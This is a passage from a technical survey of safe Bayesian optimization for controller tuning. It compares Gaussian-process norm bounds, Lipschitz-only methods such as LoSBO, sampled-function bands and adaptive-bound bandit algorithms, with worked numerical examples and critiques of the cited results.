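This multiplier can be very large. With ten measurements of size 1, λ = 0.01, length scales between 0.5 and 2, and √β = 7, the second term in the brackets is 63 and the multiplier is about 140. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing that term with a smaller number if the means are close together. In their experiments, however, they dropped the theoretical factor, set the squared multiplier to 2, and kept only the standard deviation from the shortest length scales. As their formula is written, the multiplier is then 1.4, and a normally distributed value falls outside such a range 16% of the time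 even under a correct model.

The shorter length scales still helped a lot. The table gives the share of test measurements outside the band for two of their data sets. The standard method uses a single fitted set of hyperparameters.

| Data set and training points | Capone and colleagues | Standard Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Sarcos), 850 | 8% | 98% |
| Robot arm (Sarcos), 10,000 | 1% | 97% |
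| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% |

Some of these misses may come from noise in the test measurements. But a band meant to contain the whole function shouldn't miss a third of the values, and on the house prices its coverage got worse with more data. In a separate test, Capone and colleagues simulated a one-link robot arm 100 times with ten training points. The feedback gains chosen using their band kept the tracking error within the desired limit, while those chosen using a standard Gaussian process did not.

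With this method, the user doesn't need to know the length scales exactly, but still has to justify the hyperprior and the family of kernels. The theorem also requires a known multiplier for each length scale, and the user usually has to approximate the probability of the range numerically.

### Drawing whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, give up the Gaussian process as well. The user writes f as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients, on a finite list of settings, and may pick any distribution for the coefficients that a computer can sample. The band comes from the following steps:

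1. Draw a set of coefficients, and a random error for each measurement.
2. Change the coefficients as little as possible so that the function passes through the measurements minus the drawn errors.
3. Repeat this to obtain m functions.
4. At every setting, take the lowest and highest of the m values as the limits.

The scenario approach, which the same group had used to estimate norms, determines how large m has to be. With N settings and q unknown functions, such as a reward and several safety scores, the band consists of 2Nq limits. It is enough that

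Σᵣ (m choose r)·νʳ·(1 − ν)^(m−r) ≤ κ, with r running from 0 to 2Nq − 1.

Then, with confidence 1 − κ, the band contains all the unknown functions with probability at least 1 − ν. For 1,000 settings, one function, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, this requires 21,338 draws.

Only 41 of those draws touched the edge of the band, and removing the others would have left the band unchanged. If f comes from the same distribution as the draws, the chance that it leaves the band is the average share of draws that touch the edge, here about 0.2%. The one-step condition is therefore far more cautious than ν = 0.1 requires. A second version of the method counts the draws that touch the edge and stops when there are few enough. In the same example, it needed 1,877 draws in total, including a final batch of 674, of which 28 touched the edge. Its band was also narrower over most of the interval.

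Tokmak and colleagues used this version to tune two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, the rotating-arm device from the group's earlier experiments. With 10,201 settings and three unknown functions, the one-step condition would have required more than 600,000 draws. The two safety scores limited how far the arm and the pendulum could swing. Starting from one safe setting, the search ran for 20 iterations without an unsafe experiment, and the pendulum swung much less around the upright position with the final controller.

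The safety theorem, like the group's theorem for norm estimates, covers one iteration at a time. With ν = 0.1, each of the 20 experiments may have up to a 10% chance of being unsafe. A 90% guarantee for the whole search would require ν = 0.005.

Unlike the earlier methods, this one allows f to jump. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, and if the input is continuous, it lies outside the RKHS of the usual kernels. Tokmak and colleagues built a model from Haar wavelets, which are small step functions, and drew the coefficients from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The band contained their discontinuous test function both after one measurement and after fifteen. An engineer who expects a controller to become unstable suddenly could include such steps in the model, but would have to decide how probable a large step is.

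### Why the sampled functions are not a Bayesian posterior

Tokmak and colleagues note that the distribution of the adjusted functions is a modelling assumption and generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. The two agree if the measurements are exact and the coefficients are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. If the measurements are noisy, the two differ even for such coefficients.

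Suppose a setting's score has a standard normal prior, and a single measurement with standard normal error gives 2. Bayes' rule gives the score a mean of 1 and a variance of ½, because a reading of 2 is probably due partly to noise. The sampling method subtracts a random error from 2, which gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. If scores below 0 are unsafe, the probability that the setting is unsafe is 7.9% by Bayes' rule but only 2.3% by the sampling method.

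The noise in this example is deliberately large, and the gap would be small with accurate measurements. But the theorem requires f to follow the adjusted distribution after every measurement, which would generally be false if f came from the chosen prior. Justifying the prior is therefore not enough to justify the theorem's assumption. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

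### Does a guarantee on average protect one machine?

All the bands in this section have marginal guarantees, which average over the functions the prior might produce. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) objects that this is the wrong kind of guarantee for robust control. A robust controller has to work for every model in some set, and the real machine is safe only if it belongs to that set. Because the machine is fixed, the paper requires a frequentist guarantee.

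The objection matters most for machines whose behavior changes abruptly. Under a smooth prior, the paths that leave the band tend to be those that change most between measurements, and a controller that fails suddenly at a certain gain resembles them. For such a machine, the probability that the true function leaves the band could be close to 100% instead of the stated 1%, and repeating the measurements at the same settings would not help.

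The usual reply is that the frequentist guarantee also depends on an assumption about the machine. In the same 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues accept that every application needs such an assumption, and that it can be hard to find a norm bound B that is large enough without being too conservative. If B is only a guess, nobody knows whether the guarantee covers the machine. Their theorems also assume that the kernel is given and correct, and they call how to handle fitted hyperparameters an important open question.

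Capone and colleagues point out that a hyperprior lets the data narrow down the length scales, and they see no comparable procedure for a fixed function with a bounded norm. They regard this as a strong argument for the Bayesian view. It is a good reason to think the Bayesian assumption is easier to work with, but it doesn't make a particular machine more likely to satisfy that assumption.

The owner of a single machine can check whether the data look typical of the prior, as in the example with nine points, but that check covers only the settings already measured.

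## Can a Lipschitz constant replace the norm?

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep f can be. It concerns the one function a machine actually has, so a certificate based on it needs no distribution over functions. SafeOpt also requires L, but applies it to a confidence band that depends on B. In the 2024 paper where they counted SafeOpt's failures, Fiedler and colleagues remove the band from the safety rule and keep L. They call the result Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO).

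### Permission from a slope limit

The user supplies L, a limit E on the size of any measurement error, the threshold h and a seed set of safe settings. Suppose an experiment at x′ gives the reading y′. LoSBO then permits every setting x for which

y′ − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

and earlier permissions stay in force.

The safety proof is by induction. The seed settings are safe by assumption. For any setting x added after an experiment at x′, the true score at x′ is at least y′ − E, and it can fall by at most L·|x − x′| between x′ and x. So f(x) is at least y′ − E − L·|x − x′|, which is at least h. If L and E are valid, LoSBO therefore never tries an unsafe setting, and this holds with certainty, without a failure probability δ.

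Although LoSBO's safety proof doesn't use a kernel, the algorithm still fits a Gaussian process and uses μ ± β·σ to decide which permitted setting to try next. A poor kernel or a poor β can waste experiments but cannot make LoSBO try an unsafe setting. Engineers can therefore adjust β or refit the length scale during the search, and f need not belong to the RKHS.

The table shows how far on either side of 0.5 each rule permits new settings after one exact measurement at 0.5, with E = 0 and a threshold of −0.5. The norm column uses the exact-data formula with the running example's kernel and ℓ = 1.

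| Function on [−1, 1] | Constants supplied | Reach using L | Reach using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | true values, L = 1 and B = 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.241 |
| x | both doubled | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| tanh(50x) | true values, L = 50 and B = 5.94 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| tanh(50x) | both doubled | 0.015 | 0.008 |

For the straight line, a single experiment with L = 1 certifies every safe setting. The line is the best case for this rule because it falls everywhere at the maximum rate L allows. The tanh curve is flat over most of the interval, but L has to be large enough for its steep middle, so LoSBO crosses the flat part in steps of 0.03. Doubling L halves the reach, while doubling B cuts it to about a quarter.

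An L that is too small is just as dangerous as a B that is too small. If the function is the straight line and L is set to 0.5, the reading at 0.5 would certify the whole interval as safe, including the settings that break the machine.

### Comparison with SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO and SafeOpt on 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 experiments per run. Both algorithms received a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope on a fine grid. The errors were uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. LoSBO used E = 0.02 and β = 2, while SafeOpt used either β = 2 or the valid formula with various values of B.

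The table gives results for the squared-exponential kernel. Performance is the score of the setting that the algorithm considers best, measured from the threshold and expressed as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | SafeOpt, B = 10 (true) | SafeOpt, B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that could not start | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
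| Runs with an unsafe experiment | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

(The paper elsewhere describes the first two columns' experiments with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, so the columns may not be fully comparable.)

The worst-function figures match the 2,862 and 1,338 failures in the earlier single-function experiment, so the function used there was the worst of the hundred. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the guaranteed 1%, but more than one in eight runs failed on the worst function.

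With the true norm, SafeOpt was safe but could not start in 30% of runs. Some of these failures may come from the formula for β, which adds B in full. Since the errors had a known bound, the tightest bounds of Scharnhorst and colleagues would have made better use of the same B.

LoSBO's zero failures follow from its theorem, because L and E were valid by construction. Fiedler and colleagues tested wrong kernels but not wrong values of L or E. When a Matérn kernel's length scale was set four times too long, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings even though its B was the true norm under the original kernel. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, such an error can multiply the norm by up to eight, so B was probably no longer valid. The paper reports failures in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, so one of these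 figures must be wrong.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO checks a finite grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. It treats every setting within a distance of (y′ − E − h)/L of a measured one as safe, and searches each of these balls by gradient-based optimization for the setting with the highest μ + β·σ. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on standard functions with two, six and ten parameters. That range covers most current practice, since the vast majority of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tune fewer than ten.

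### A test on a car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several safety scores and tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. Each experiment was a lap of a test track at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 metre, it also could not turn faster than 0.2 radians per second, which rules out controllers that oscillate. The algorithm permits a setting only if, for each safety score, at least one measurement certifies it.

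The team scaled every parameter to between 0 and 1. When tuning one parameter, they set L to 4 for the first score and 1.5 for the second. For three parameters, they raised the first value to 10. They chose these numbers from expert knowledge and simulations. Neither search left the safe range. Fifteen laps with one parameter improved the tracking score by 70%, and 13 further laps with three parameters added about 28%.

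The steps had to be small because the second safety score can never exceed 0.2. If its noise limit was 0.1, as in the simulations, one lap could extend the permitted range by at most 0.1/1.5, or about 7% of a parameter's range.

The test shows that the method is practical but gives little evidence about its safety advantage. A version of SafeOpt for several safety scores had no violations either in 100 simulated runs of each setup. On the car, a communication fault corrupted some readings. Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to them, but the proof does not cover a safety reading that is too high by more than E.

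(The printed rule combines the latest reading with every permitted setting, as though the car had produced that reading at all of them. Their proof uses only the setting of that lap, and so should any implementation.)

### A norm bound is also a slope limit

The two assumptions are more closely related than they look. With B and the kernel distance d_k, Tokmak and colleagues did without L in their version of SafeOpt. Since d_k(x, x′) is the norm of the difference between the bumps at x and x′, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

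|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖·d_k(x, x′).Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this as a Lipschitz condition in the kernel distance, with the norm as its constant. LoSBO works with any distance, so an engineer could even run it with d_k as the distance and B in place of L.

In ordinary distance, whether a norm bound gives a Lipschitz constant depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel exp(−|x − z|²/γ²), d_k is at most √2·|x − x′|/γ, so L = √2·B/γ is a valid Lipschitz constant. For the running example's kernel, d_k is about √(2|x − x′|/ℓ) at short distances. With ℓ = 1 and B = 1.5275, f may then change by 0.22 over a distance of 0.01, whereas L = 1 allows a change of only 0.01. The function |x|^(3/4) has a norm of 1.59 on [−1, 1] under this kernel, but it has no Lipschitz constant because it is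 infinitely steep at zero.

Fiedler proves the general version. If the kernel is Lipschitz in ordinary distance, the functions in its RKHS are only guaranteed to change by at most a constant times the square root of the distance. A norm bound B still implies continuity whenever the kernel is continuous, but it implies a Lipschitz constant of C·B exactly when d_k(x, x′) never exceeds C·|x − x′|.

(Fiedler also offers a different test, which asks whether the kernel is a sum of products fᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x′) of functions with a common Lipschitz constant. The running example's kernel passes it although its space contains |x|^(3/4), so the test is unreliable. The proof wrongly assumes that a sum of absolute values is no larger than the square root of the sum of squares.)

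A Lipschitz constant L does not in general imply a norm bound B. For example, the line f(x) = x has L = 1 but lies outside the squared-exponential RKHS. L and a limit on the function's height yield a B only in special cases, such as the running example's kernel with one dial.

A norm bound also limits the function over the whole region jointly. If the function is steep in one place, it can vary less elsewhere, which is why the exact-data formula can subtract ‖s‖². The Lipschitz constant L limits the slope in each place separately, so a steep section at one end of the interval does not tighten the limits at the other.

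### Noise and incomplete searches

Normally distributed errors have no limit E, but a probability guarantee is still easy to get for a planned number of experiments, because only readings that are too high endanger safety. With 30 experiments, setting E to 3.4 standard deviations gives about a 99% probability that no reading is too high by more than E.

LoSBO bases its lower limit on the highest single reading rather than on an average. If the errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and E = 0.1, nine readings at one setting bring the lower limit to within 0.02 of the true score on average. If the engineer cautiously chooses E = 0.2, the limit stays at least 0.1 below the true score, however many readings there are. An average would keep improving with more readings, provided the errors cancel out. LoSBO does not need them to cancel, so it tolerates a constant sensor bias of up to E.

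Fiedler and colleagues give a practical reason for making E twice the true noise limit. When a setting's true value is just above the threshold, the setting is safe, but noise may push the reading below the threshold and the operator may then trigger an emergency stop. The doubled E prevents these false alarms. For the straight line with errors of up to 0.1, it also keeps LoSBO from ever permitting the settings between −0.5 and −0.4.

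SafeOpt provably finds a nearly optimal reachable setting eventually. The proof relies on one model to control both safety and exploration, so it does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they never observed one.

### Averaging readings with a Lipschitz constant

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps L but reintroduces averaging. The agent, for example a planetary rover, moves across a finite grid of locations. It knows where each move leads, but not how safe or rewarding each location is. The safety and reward functions have a known Lipschitz constant, and the errors need only have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

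The estimate at a location is a weighted average of all readings within a distance b. The weighting function is also called a kernel, but here it only decides how much each reading counts, and the method uses no RKHS. If n readings count equally and the grid has N locations, the error is at most

L·b + R·(√(1 + n)/n)·√(2 ln((2N/δ)·√(1 + n)))

at all locations and times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is there because the score at a location within distance b can differ by up to L·b. The second shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the errors cancel out. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) had already used this kind of average to tune controllers.

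The agent uses L to extend the safe region from the lower limit at each location, as SafeOpt does. It also checks that it can reach each new location and return through safe locations. The resulting guarantee is frequentist and does not involve B. Unlike LoSBO, the method has a proof that exploration ends after finitely many moves and leaves the agent with a nearly optimal policy within the safe region.

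In a test on a grid of 400 locations, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, R = 0.04, b = 1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the formula gives an error limit of 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The limit never drops below 0.08 unless the user chooses a smaller b, which leaves fewer readings to average. The method is much faster to compute than a Gaussian process but, as they acknowledge, needs more measurements.

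They also simulated a rover on a map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. Their agent made no unsafe moves, and a Gaussian process method made one. They report that their method certified 1,979 locations as safe and the Gaussian process method certified 674, but the map has only 1,600 locations, so the figure of 1,979 cannot be right. They reused L = 0.08 from the artificial grid, although there is no reason to think that value fits the slopes around a Martian crater.

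### Is L easier to know than B?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that engineers can interpret. The Lipschitz constant L has a physical meaning, and it has the further advantage of staying the same when the kernel changes. Menn and colleagues add that nobody can prove such an assumption, so practitioners must at least be able to judge whether it is realistic. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case.

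In their 2025 paper on estimating the norm, Tokmak and colleagues reply that L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They are right about estimates from data, since the hidden spike in the earlier example raised L from 1 to 101 without changing any measurement. Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule out estimating L from measurements when safety is critical, because those measurements must already be safe.

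Safe measurements can also lead to an estimate of L that is too small. Suppose f(x) = x for positive x but 5x for negative x. Measurements between 0 and 1 would give L = 1. After an exact reading at 0.5, LoSBO with L = 1 would permit the setting −0.5, where the score is −2.5. Controllers close to instability can behave like this. If the score jumps, no L is large enough.

But engineers rarely have only data. They can test unsafe settings in a simulator without risk, and the steepest slope they find there is a reasonable starting point for L. Choosing the final value still takes judgment. For the car's second safety score, Menn and colleagues used L = 3 in simulation and L = 1.5 on the road.

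One could also calculate a norm bound from the simulator, but it would be much less likely to hold for the real machine. If the simulator misses a ripple as small as the earlier cos(8x) example, a modest margin on L is enough to account for it, but the ripple's norm under the squared-exponential kernel is in the thousands.

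## Can an algorithm start with a small bound and raise it?

An engineer who can't justify a value for B or L might start with a small guess and raise it during the search. If B grows without limit, it will eventually exceed the true norm. This approach has been proven to work for ordinary optimization, where a bad trial results only in a poor score.

The proof concerns regret, which is the sum of the shortfalls over all trials. The shortfall of a trial is the highest value of f minus the value of f at the setting tried. An algorithm has "no regret" if the average shortfall per trial goes to zero, so total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of trials.

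### A bound that grows with the search

*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) starts from GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the setting where the upper limit of the confidence band, μ + β·σ, is highest. Each trial either returns a good score or shows that the upper limit was too high. But if the norm bound B is too small, the upper limit can lie below an undiscovered peak, and the algorithm may never look there.

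Their version, A-GP-UCB, starts with guesses B₀ and ℓ₀ for the norm bound and the length scale. At trial t it uses

ℓₜ = ℓ₀/g(t) and Bₜ = b(t)·g(t)ᵈ·B₀,

where d is the number of dials, and b and g are functions that start at 1 and grow without limit. Raising b allows larger norms, and raising g allows sharper features.

The factor g(t)ᵈ is there because shortening the length scale also changes the norm of f. By a lemma of Bull's, a function in the RKHS stays in it when every length scale shrinks by a factor of g, and its squared norm grows by at most gᵈ. Under the running example's kernel, for instance, going from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 0.1 raises the squared norm of the straight line from 2.33 to 4.43, well within the permitted factor of 10. So once Bₜ has overtaken the norm of f, it stays ahead. (The lemma limits the squared norm, so a factor of g(t) to the power d/2 would have been enough.)

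Let t₀ be the first trial at which both the length scale and the bound are valid. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after t trials is at most

2‖f‖·t₀ + βₜ·√(C·t·γₜ).

Here βₜ is the usual multiplier computed with Bₜ, γₜ is the maximal information gain, and C depends on the noise. Before t₀ the confidence band may not contain f, but for kernels with k(x, x) = 1, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every x, so the regret of each trial is at most 2‖f‖. After t₀ the standard analysis of GP-UCB applies. The algorithm does not use t₀, which appears only in the proof.

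The drawback is that Bₜ keeps growing after t₀, which causes unnecessary exploration. For the squared-exponential kernel, this multiplies the leading term of the regret limit by up to b(t)·g(t)^(3d/2). If b(t) = g(t) = ln t, the growth is slow enough for the average shortfall to vanish eventually, but after 1,000 trials the extra factor is about 125 with one dial and 750,000 with four. The actual regret may be far below the limit, but a guarantee this loose is of little use for predicting the regret of a search with a few hundred experiments.

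Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore also propose tying the growth to the data. The user chooses a reference curve for the regret, such as t^0.9, and the algorithm enlarges its function class whenever its regret estimate falls below the curve.

In one experiment, the functions had a norm of 4, but B₀ was set to 0.25. GP-UCB failed to converge with this B₀, even with the correct length scale. A-GP-UCB got close to the best setting, although its initial length scale was also ten times too long. In another experiment, the function was almost linear except for a bump that contained the maximum. A Bayesian fit overestimated the length scale by a factor of about two and missed the bump, while A-GP-UCB found it.

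Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, point out that A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer length scale, even if the shorter ones bring no improvement. Their algorithm keeps several candidates in use, occasionally adds more demanding ones, and drops any whose trials score clearly worse than the others'. Compared with an optimizer that has the best length scale and norm bound from the start, its regret bound is larger by a factor of order d·ln g·ln b, while A-GP-UCB's is larger by b·gᵈ. With two inputs and b = g = 10, that is about 11 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Each trial before the first valid candidate can still add regret of up to twice the norm.

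### The trials before the bound is valid

Suppose the true norm is 10, and B starts at 1 and doubles every ten trials. B is then 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the first four blocks of ten, so none of the first 40 trials has a valid certificate. B first becomes a valid bound at trial 41, when it reaches 16.

The regret from the 40 trials is limited. Each adds at most 20, so together they add at most 800, which averages 0.08 per trial over 10,000 trials. But if one of the 40 destroys the machine, there are no later trials to bring the average down.

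A trial without a valid certificate may still be safe. But in the straight-line example, a schedule starting at B = 0.7 would break the machine on its second trial, long before the first doubling.

The engineer can't just wait for the uncertified phase to end, because its length depends on the unknown norm. If the norm were 1,000 instead of 10, the first valid certificate would come at trial 101. Finitely many measurements can't bound the norm from above, so they can't show that B has become large enough. Raising B whenever the data contradict it doesn't help either, because an exact measurement contradicts B only by falling outside the band.

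Raising the bound faster shortens the uncertified phase, but the regret guarantee requires the bound to grow slowly. The table compares three schedules that start at B = 1, for the squared-exponential kernel with one dial and a correct length scale.

| Schedule for B | Uncertified trials if the norm is 10 | Uncertified trials if the norm is 100 | Does the theorem make the average shortfall vanish? |
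|---|---|---|---|
| ln t, but at least 1 | 22,026 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | Yes |
| t^0.4 | about 316 | about 100,000 | Yes |
| Doubling every ten trials | 40 | 70 | No |

There is also a more basic conflict with safe search, which must avoid part of the search region. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that, with unknown hyperparameters, an algorithm can avoid missing a hidden peak only if its trials eventually cover the whole region.

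SafeOpt would also need changes to use a growing bound. It intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so whenever B grew, it would have to recompute all its intervals and remove from the safe set any points that no longer qualified.

An algorithm can learn from its errors if the engineer accepts some unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes no norm bound and nothing else about the safety function except a known safe starting point. The user has to allow a share α of trials to be unsafe, where α can be as small as desired but not zero. The algorithm uses online conformal prediction, which recalibrates uncertainty intervals according to how reliable the earlier ones were. The share of unsafe trials is certain to be at most α if the safety readings are exact, and stays within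 that limit with a chosen probability if they are noisy. If α = 0.05, up to five of 100 trials may be unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests many molecules and wants to limit how many turn out to have side effects. The guarantee is much less useful to someone with a single quadrotor, because one unsafe trial may destroy it.

### Linear functions

For linear functions, an algorithm can work without a norm bound. In a linear bandit problem, each option is a list x of d numbers, and its average reward is the inner product of x with an unknown list θ. The length ‖θ‖ corresponds to the RKHS norm, and the standard algorithm, OFUL, requires an upper bound on it. In *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits*, Gales, Sethuraman and Jun (2022) ran OFUL with a bound of 1 on problems where ‖θ‖ was about 100. On one of these problems, OFUL's regret grew almost in proportion to the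 number of trials.

They propose two replacements. The first, NAOFUL, still has an uncertified phase. In OFUL's confidence band, the norm contributes a term √λ·‖θ‖, where λ controls the smoothing. NAOFUL replaces this term with R√d, where R is the noise level, and reduces λ over time. With λ = R²d/t^α, where α now sets how fast λ shrinks, the replacement is large enough once t^(α/2) is at least ‖θ‖. This amounts to assuming a norm bound of t^(α/2) at trial t. If ‖θ‖ = 10 and α = 1, the band may be wrong for about the first 100 trials. The regret after T trials is of order dR√T, as with a known norm, plus a term that depends on ‖θ‖ but hardly grows with T.

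The second algorithm, OLSOFUL, works when the options stay the same throughout. It first runs roughly d·log d trials on options that together cover every direction, then estimates θ by least squares without smoothing. The formula for its confidence band does not include the norm of θ, and its regret is of the same order as OFUL's with a known norm.

OLSOFUL chooses its warm-up options without regard to safety, and each can fall short by up to 2‖θ‖. But an engineer whose seed set covers every direction could choose the warm-up options from that set. The resulting band would be valid without a norm bound, just as two exact measurements determine a straight line. This requires f to be linear. The RKHS of the running example has infinitely many directions, so no finite warm-up covers them all. Gales and colleagues leave kernels to future work, partly because reducing λ would steadily increase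 the effective number of dimensions.

### An unknown kernel

A growing bound eventually becomes valid only if f belongs to the RKHS for some length scale. The squared-exponential RKHS contains no straight lines at any length scale, so the bound would never become valid for f(x) = x. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could also add rougher kernels over time.

Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that an algorithm that doesn't know how rough the kernel should be cannot achieve the lowest possible regret at every level of roughness. With one dial and a known kernel, the lowest achievable regret grows roughly like T^0.75 for the running example's kernel and T^0.625 for the next smoother member of the Matérn family. They show that an algorithm that achieves T^0.625 on the smoother functions must have a regret of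 at least about T^0.79 on some of the rougher ones. To keep its regret low on smooth functions, the algorithm can run only a few trials in regions that look poor, so it can miss a narrow peak that a rough function may have there. The argument resembles the proof that no honest confidence band can adapt to an unknown smoothness.

They also show that the existing method CORRAL matches this limit up to logarithmic factors in certain cases. CORRAL divides the trials among several optimizers, each with a different kernel and norm bound, and requires one of these pairs to be correct. Since T^0.79 grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall goes to zero. When the goal is low regret, an unknown kernel therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In a safe search, however, the rough function might have a narrow pit instead of a peak, and the algorithm would have to rule out the pit without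 trying it.

### Starting high and lowering the bound

The cautious alternative is to start with a B that is almost certainly large enough and lower it as data arrive. Suder and Laber (2025), in *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits*, do this for linear bandits. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ lies in an ellipsoid around its estimate θ̂, so the distance from the origin to the farthest point of the ellipsoid limits ‖θ‖. After each trial, they replace B with

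min{B, ‖θ̂‖ + β/√e},

where e measures how much the trials have revealed about the least explored direction.

In five-dimensional simulations with a true norm of 5.77, existing algorithms with B = 1 failed to find the best option, and with B = 100 they lost a lot of reward to early exploration. Suder and Laber's algorithm also started with B = 100, but it had the lowest regret of the methods that were not given the true norm.

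The formula can't lower B until the trials have covered every direction. As long as one direction is unexplored, e equals the smoothing parameter λ. Since β contains the term √λ·B, β/√e is at least B, and the minimum is the old B. In an RKHS with infinitely many dimensions, some direction is always unexplored, so the formula would always return the initial B. Lowering B safely requires an upper bound on the norm, which the data alone can't provide.

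A B that is too large causes a further problem in a safe search, which tries a setting only if the lower end of the band there is above the safety threshold. A large B pushes the lower end down and can keep the search at its starting point. GP-UCB, which follows the upper end, would instead explore too much but still collect data. With B = 100 in the straight-line example, one exact measurement at 0.5 certifies only the settings within 0.00005 of 0.5. The engineer would need data from other settings to justify a lower B, but couldn't try those settings until B was lowered.

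The 2025 algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues avoids this deadlock by calculating a finite B before it tries any new setting, but the calculation depends on the algorithm's assumed distribution of functions.
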